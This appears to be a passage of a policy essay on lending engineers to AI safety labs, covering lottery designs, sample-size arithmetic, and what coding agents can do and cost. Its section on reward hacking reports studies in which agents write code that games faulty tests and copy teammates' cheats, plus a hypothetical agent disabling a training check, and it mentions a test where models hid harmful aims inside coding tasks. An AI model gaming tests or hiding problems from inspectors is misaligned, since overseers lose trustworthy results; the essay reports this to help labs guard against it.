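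Research on support staff in general is encouraging but vague. *Crossing the hurdle* (2013), a study of individual academics, found that those in departments with more technical and administrative staff per researcher published more and were less likely to publish nothing. The study cannot separate the effect of technicians from that of administrators, and the link may partly reflect successful departments being able to afford more of both. In an older field study, *Organizational Staffing and Productivity in Basic and Applied Research*, new technicians initially raised a research unit's output more than new scientists did, though less so in applied work. If the same is true in computing, short loans of engineers would benefit from this early effect.

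### Strong labs win the engineers

All these studies have the same problem as almost every success story about lent engineers, which is that good labs get more help and would have done well without it.

Suppose a panel gives engineers to eight labs that each publish six papers a year, and turns down eight that each publish four. Two years later, the first group publishes 6.5 papers per lab a year and the second still publishes four. The gap is now 2.5 papers, but it was already two before any engineer arrived. Even the additional half a paper may have another cause, such as a new grant that the panel knew about.

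Comparing a lab only with its own past carries the opposite risk, that a useful engineer could seem to have achieved nothing. Panels favour applicants who have just had an excellent year, which is often partly luck. Their output will then tend to fall back towards normal, which could hide the engineer's contribution.

Researchers differ enough in productivity for the selection of labs to matter a great deal. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimated productivity from a survey of professors at about 150 American institutions. Within a broad field, a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th, and within narrower fields about 29 times. They inferred this from how much salary the professors said they would give up for research funding or for fewer administrative duties, and they regard the results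 as upper bounds. Even if the true ratio is only five, a panel that is modestly good at spotting strong labs will create a bigger productivity gap between winners and losers than an engineer could.

### A lottery among near-equal applicants

A funder can remove this bias by leaving part of the choice to chance. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have drawn lots for grants. Funders usually set a minimum standard and draw from every proposal that meets it. The paper points out that this method can let a clearly worse proposal beat a clearly better one.

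A draw limited to proposals near the funding line avoids most of that unfairness. NERC (2025), Britain's funder of environmental science, analysed such a scheme and concluded that randomising was cheap and could spare panels the work of ranking proposals that were almost equally good. Randomising had only a small effect on bias, because panels still decided which proposals entered the draw. The remaining bias matters less for measuring what engineers achieve, since every proposal in the draw has already passed the same judgement.

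A programme that lends engineers to safety labs could work as follows:

1. A panel picks out the applications it would certainly support and those it would certainly reject. The rest are too close to rank.
2. The certain winners get engineers, but the evaluators leave them out of the comparison.
3. The programme draws lots among the close applications for eight more places. Before the draw, every lab in it agrees to provide the same information two years later, whether it wins or loses.
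4. People who do not know which labs won then judge the results. They check whether the lab finished the planned experiment, how long it took, and whether a stranger can run the code.

The difficulty is the number of projects. To detect an effect of d standard deviations as reliably as in the clinical trial example (80% of the time), each group needs approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

For an effect of half a standard deviation, this gives 63 projects per group, or 64 with a small-sample correction. At eight awards a year, the programme would need eight years to make enough awards and another two to see the last results. For an effect half as large, it would need about 250 projects per group, and making that many awards would take about 31 years.

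Half a standard deviation is also a large effect to expect from an engineer if the measure is papers. In *Research groups*, a study of group size and output, the average group had published 22 papers in five years, with a standard deviation of 18.8. To raise that average by half a standard deviation, an engineer would have to add more than nine papers over the same period, an increase of 43%. Group size explained less than a fifth of the variation, so comparing only labs of similar size would not reduce it much.

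Adjusting for each lab's earlier results would help more. If earlier and later results correlate at 0.7, the number of projects needed falls by about half, to 33 per group, which eight awards a year would supply in just over four years. Following three losing labs for every winner would also reduce the number of awards needed, from 64 to about 42. But at eight awards a year, that requires 32 applicants of nearly equal quality each year, and Sheffield's competition for engineers attracted only 35 applicants in total in 2025. Several funders could instead run the same draw and combine their results.

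A lottery might attract more applicants. Applications for the British Academy's small research grants rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 in a recent round after it introduced random selection. About 60% of applicants pass its quality check and enter the draw. A larger pool is good for the experiment but gives reviewers more to read.

Even a well-run lottery can underestimate the benefit. If an engineer builds a tool for one lab and releases it, the losing labs may use it too, which shrinks the difference between the groups even though the engineer has helped more labs. The engineers' work will also change over eight years, especially as AI makes code easier to write, so the final result would partly reflect work that engineers no longer do.

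To test an engineer against a cash grant, the funder would give losing applicants the cost of an engineer, about $127,500 for six months. They would probably spend most of it on people. When an American lab's funding rises by $100,000, about three-quarters of the extra direct spending goes to employees, according to *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*. A test with 64 engineers and 64 cash grants would cost $16.3 million, and it might still be too small to detect a difference, because the difference between two kinds of help is likely to be smaller than the difference between help and none.

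A funder could get its first answers much sooner, within a single round of applications, by offering each successful lab a choice between an engineer for six months and a sum of cash, set at random between $40,000 and $160,000. If most labs took $60,000 over an engineer who costs $127,500, the programme would be hard to justify by the labs' own judgment. If most turned down $150,000, the programme would be giving them something they could not easily buy. Bertolotti and colleagues had to rely on hypothetical choices, and found that the median researcher would give up only 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding. Here the choice would be real, and both options would support the same research. The labs' choices would still not reflect the value of the code to other labs.

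## What coding agents change

A lab that took the cash instead of a lent engineer could spend part of it on coding agents. Agents already do most of the programming at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic disclosed this in a filing in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a short Chinese report on the amended filing, puts Claude's share of September's code contributions at over 90% and reports that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

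The amount of code is a poor measure of research, because an agent may write a thousand lines where ten would do. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

### What it means to finish a task half the time

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, measures agents by their time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

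The other half of the attempts fail, and the person relying on the result has to find out which ones. This is easy if a computer can check the answer, because the lab can throw away the failures and try again. (Trying again doesn't always work, since 50% is an average and a model may fail at a particular task every time.) It is harder if a person has to judge. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, and a reviewer mistakenly accepts a fraction f of its failures. The share of accepted results that are wrong is:

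(1 − p)f ÷ [p + (1 − p)f]

If half of an agent's attempts fail and the reviewer misses one failure in five, 17% of the accepted results are wrong. If the reviewer misses half of the failures, a third of the accepted results are wrong.

Agents also do worse on the tasks of everyday research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents. They finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs a trained model.

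A lab that wants an agent to succeed 80% of the time has to give it much shorter tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with a projection based on METR's chart. The projection was that agents would succeed 80% of the time on tasks almost 27 hours long, but Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam is arguing for a position, and he acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make agents look unreliable at any length. Still, a safety lab's daily work is probably more like OpenAI's than like a set of tasks chosen because a computer can check them.

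Evidence on agents goes out of date quickly. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* repeats the best-known result of METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools using early-2025 models slowed experienced developers by 19%. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave each of them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't measure how much either model helped, but it shows how much difference a newer model can make on a job that a safety lab might give a lent engineer.

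### Sorting the work at ETH Zürich

If a group ran the ETH Zürich experiment on emergent misalignment again in late 2026, a reasonable division of the work would be:

| Work | Who can do it | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Converting dataset files and removing duplicates | An agent | Checking a sample |
| Restarting failed jobs and retrying missing answers | An agent | Setting a spending limit |
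| Packaging the code for release | An agent | Reading the instructions as a stranger would |
| Labelling questions by subject | An agent, under review | Reading the labels |
| Marking where the answer begins in each chat format | An agent, under review | Looking at the exact text the model learns from |
| Splitting a large model across several chips | An agent, under review | Comparing the output with a known result |
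| Writing instructions for the AI graders | An agent, under review | Grading a sample by hand |
| Getting chips, accounts and money | A person | Applying, and answering for how the group uses them |
| Security | A person | Deciding what each agent may read, run and spend |
| Long or expensive training runs | A person, with agents watching | Deciding when to stop and what to change |
| Judging a surprising result | A person | Deciding which checks would settle it |

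Some of the short jobs need the most careful review. An agent could write the code for chat formats in minutes, but if it marked the wrong text as the answer, training would probably still finish and produce believable numbers.

Long runs need a person for a different reason. Judging by OpenAI's 79% figure, an agent could have noticed the spikes in Marin's 2025 run, but the engineer also had to decide what to do about them.

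Security takes more work with agents because they need access to the cluster to be useful. An agent with a student's full permissions could delete another group's files or use up the month's budget overnight. A lab like the one at ETH, which trains models to misbehave on purpose, also has to keep those models well away from the agents that run its experiments.

Agents are weakest at judging what is worth measuring and whether a result is real. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation is close to what a safety researcher does when planning a test for deception. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

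Other tests found that agents fall short of replacing staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on checkable tasks, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

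### How cheating spreads through a team of agents

A lab with several agents will usually let them read one another's code, as human colleagues do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when one of them cheats. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced whatever the faulty test expected.

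When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When Vaid showed agents a record of their teammates' submissions that included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests also increased cheating, even without an example to copy. Of 68 agents working alone who were told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this and saw no earlier work.

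These figures are for one OpenAI model, and others behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so a lab can't rely on choosing a model by its developer.

In one experiment, catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 still cheated. They may have learned a working method from the record despite the rejection.

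Something similar could easily happen in a safety lab. Suppose a lab's training code stops when it can't handle a model's chat format, as the ETH group's does, and the lab tells a team of agents that the job is done when every run finishes. One agent disables the check so its run finishes, and the next agent with the same problem finds that workaround. The lab ends up with a full table of results, but some come from models trained on the wrong text.

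Some precautions against cheating by coding agents take little effort. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 did after a second warning. But a warning helped much less once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. A lab should therefore fix a faulty test as soon as an agent reports it, delete bad code from the shared record instead of just marking it rejected, and start each new task with a new agent.

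Cheating may be much rarer in an ordinary lab than in these experiments, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task contained a faulty test. But a lab that writes its own tests in a hurry will have some faulty ones, and needs someone who can recognise them.

### What agents cost a lab

An academic group can spend very little on agents or far more than an engineer would cost. In *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, political economist Andy Hall describes a new Stanford lab (unconnected with Marin) where more than ten research fellows each have a subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At an illustrative $200 a month, ten subscriptions would cost $24,000 a year, less than a tenth of the $255,000 estimated earlier for a research engineer. But Udinmwen reports that agents can cost a single researcher up to $23,000 a day, enough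 to pay for about 18 such engineers for the day.

For many tasks, the time spent checking will cost more than the agent. Take a task that would occupy an engineer for 27 hours, or $5,670 at the $210 an hour worked out earlier. Suppose each attempt by an agent costs $300, succeeds half the time, and takes someone equally well paid c hours to check. If failures are random and the checker catches them all, the lab needs two attempts on average, so the agent is cheaper when:

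2 × ($300 + $210c) < $5,670

This holds if each check takes less than about 12 hours. Even a free agent would raise the limit only to 13.5 hours. A lab would usually save more by making its results quicker to check than by finding a cheaper agent.

Agents also increase demand for GPU time, because they make experiments easy to start. Hall describes AutoResearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training script, trains for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the result improves. It runs about twelve experiments an hour. A lab with four GPUs could keep them all busy this way and still have a queue, and fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model takes far more compute than five minutes on one GPU. With agents, such a lab might be short of compute instead of engineers.

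Some funders, including the Alignment Project and Laude's Slingshots, already help with computing. A lab should check whether such help covers a commercial agent or only rented chips before counting on it. Hall thinks funders still spend too much on five-year grants and conference travel. He argues that they could fund a team of researchers with a serious computing budget for less than the cost of one endowed professorship.

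### Who still needs an engineer

Hall's lab offers the best evidence that agents could replace a lent engineer. The group tried to build a live results dashboard around its election model but failed because it didn't have enough time for the engineering. Four months later, Claude Code built one in a couple of hours.

The lab also used Claude Code to build a test close to AI safety research. It has 138 scenarios in which someone asks a model to help with an authoritarian project, such as rigging another model to hide safety problems from inspectors. The software sends each scenario to five models and rotates the graders so that no model grades its own answers. Claude and ChatGPT refused every direct request, but all five models complied almost every time when the same purpose was hidden in a coding task. A few years ago, a professor without programmers might have asked BERI for help with a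 project like this.

Hall is an enthusiast, and OpenAI paid for the series in which his essay appeared, although the publisher kept editorial control. Claude repeated and extended his 2020 study of postal voting in under an hour; the original took several months. Hall had a doctoral student redo Claude's work by hand. The student found some mistakes, but the two sets of data had a correlation above 0.99. A few wrong counties could still matter if they were the ones that had just changed their voting rules, and no lab has the resources to redo every project by hand.

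How fast agents are improving is another argument against lending engineers. If the length of the tasks agents can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow nearly sixfold over the nine months of the Dutch competition, and by the end agents may already have done the work a proposal asked for.

*Building AI Research Fleets*, an essay from early 2025 addressed to AI safety organisations, makes the opposite case. It compares research with financial trading, where firms reorganised around programs and the specialists who build and run them, rather than simply replacing each trader with a program. The essay recommends that safety organisations keep thorough documentation for agents to work from and make one person responsible for automation. If this is right, a few people who can build systems for automating research become more valuable as agents improve.

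Two of Hall's colleagues, Yiqing Xu and Leo Yang, have built a system of this kind for checking published studies. Researchers decide in advance which checks to run. Agents then collect the data and code from dozens of papers and run the checks. Earlier projects of similar size took the team three to four years.

Hall expected agents to make his lab smaller, but found that he needed more people to come up with ideas, apply judgement and guide the agents. However, he hired research fellows rather than engineers, so his experience shows only that agents need supervision, which a good student may be able to provide. AI companies offer better evidence about engineers. In September, OpenAI described its agents as able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction (*Research acceleration*, 2026), yet it has still advertised for research engineers. But a company that trains the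 largest models has far more complicated software than a university lab.

The disagreement is partly about which engineers a programme would lend. Agents can now do most of the work of a junior engineer who turns clear specifications into code, and do it faster and for less money. A senior engineer can decide what agents may access or change, write tests that are hard to cheat, and notice when a plausible number is wrong. Few PIs have time for this work, and most students don't have enough experience to do it.

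Most labs would not need that expert all year. The expert could spend a month setting up one lab's agents, move to the next, and return to check the code before an important final run. A group training models on the scale of Marin's would still need its own engineers. The expert's job may also change quickly, since models went from clearly below METR's bar for designing evaluations to slightly above it in only a year. A funder that hires a team for five years should expect to rewrite the job descriptions well before the term ends.
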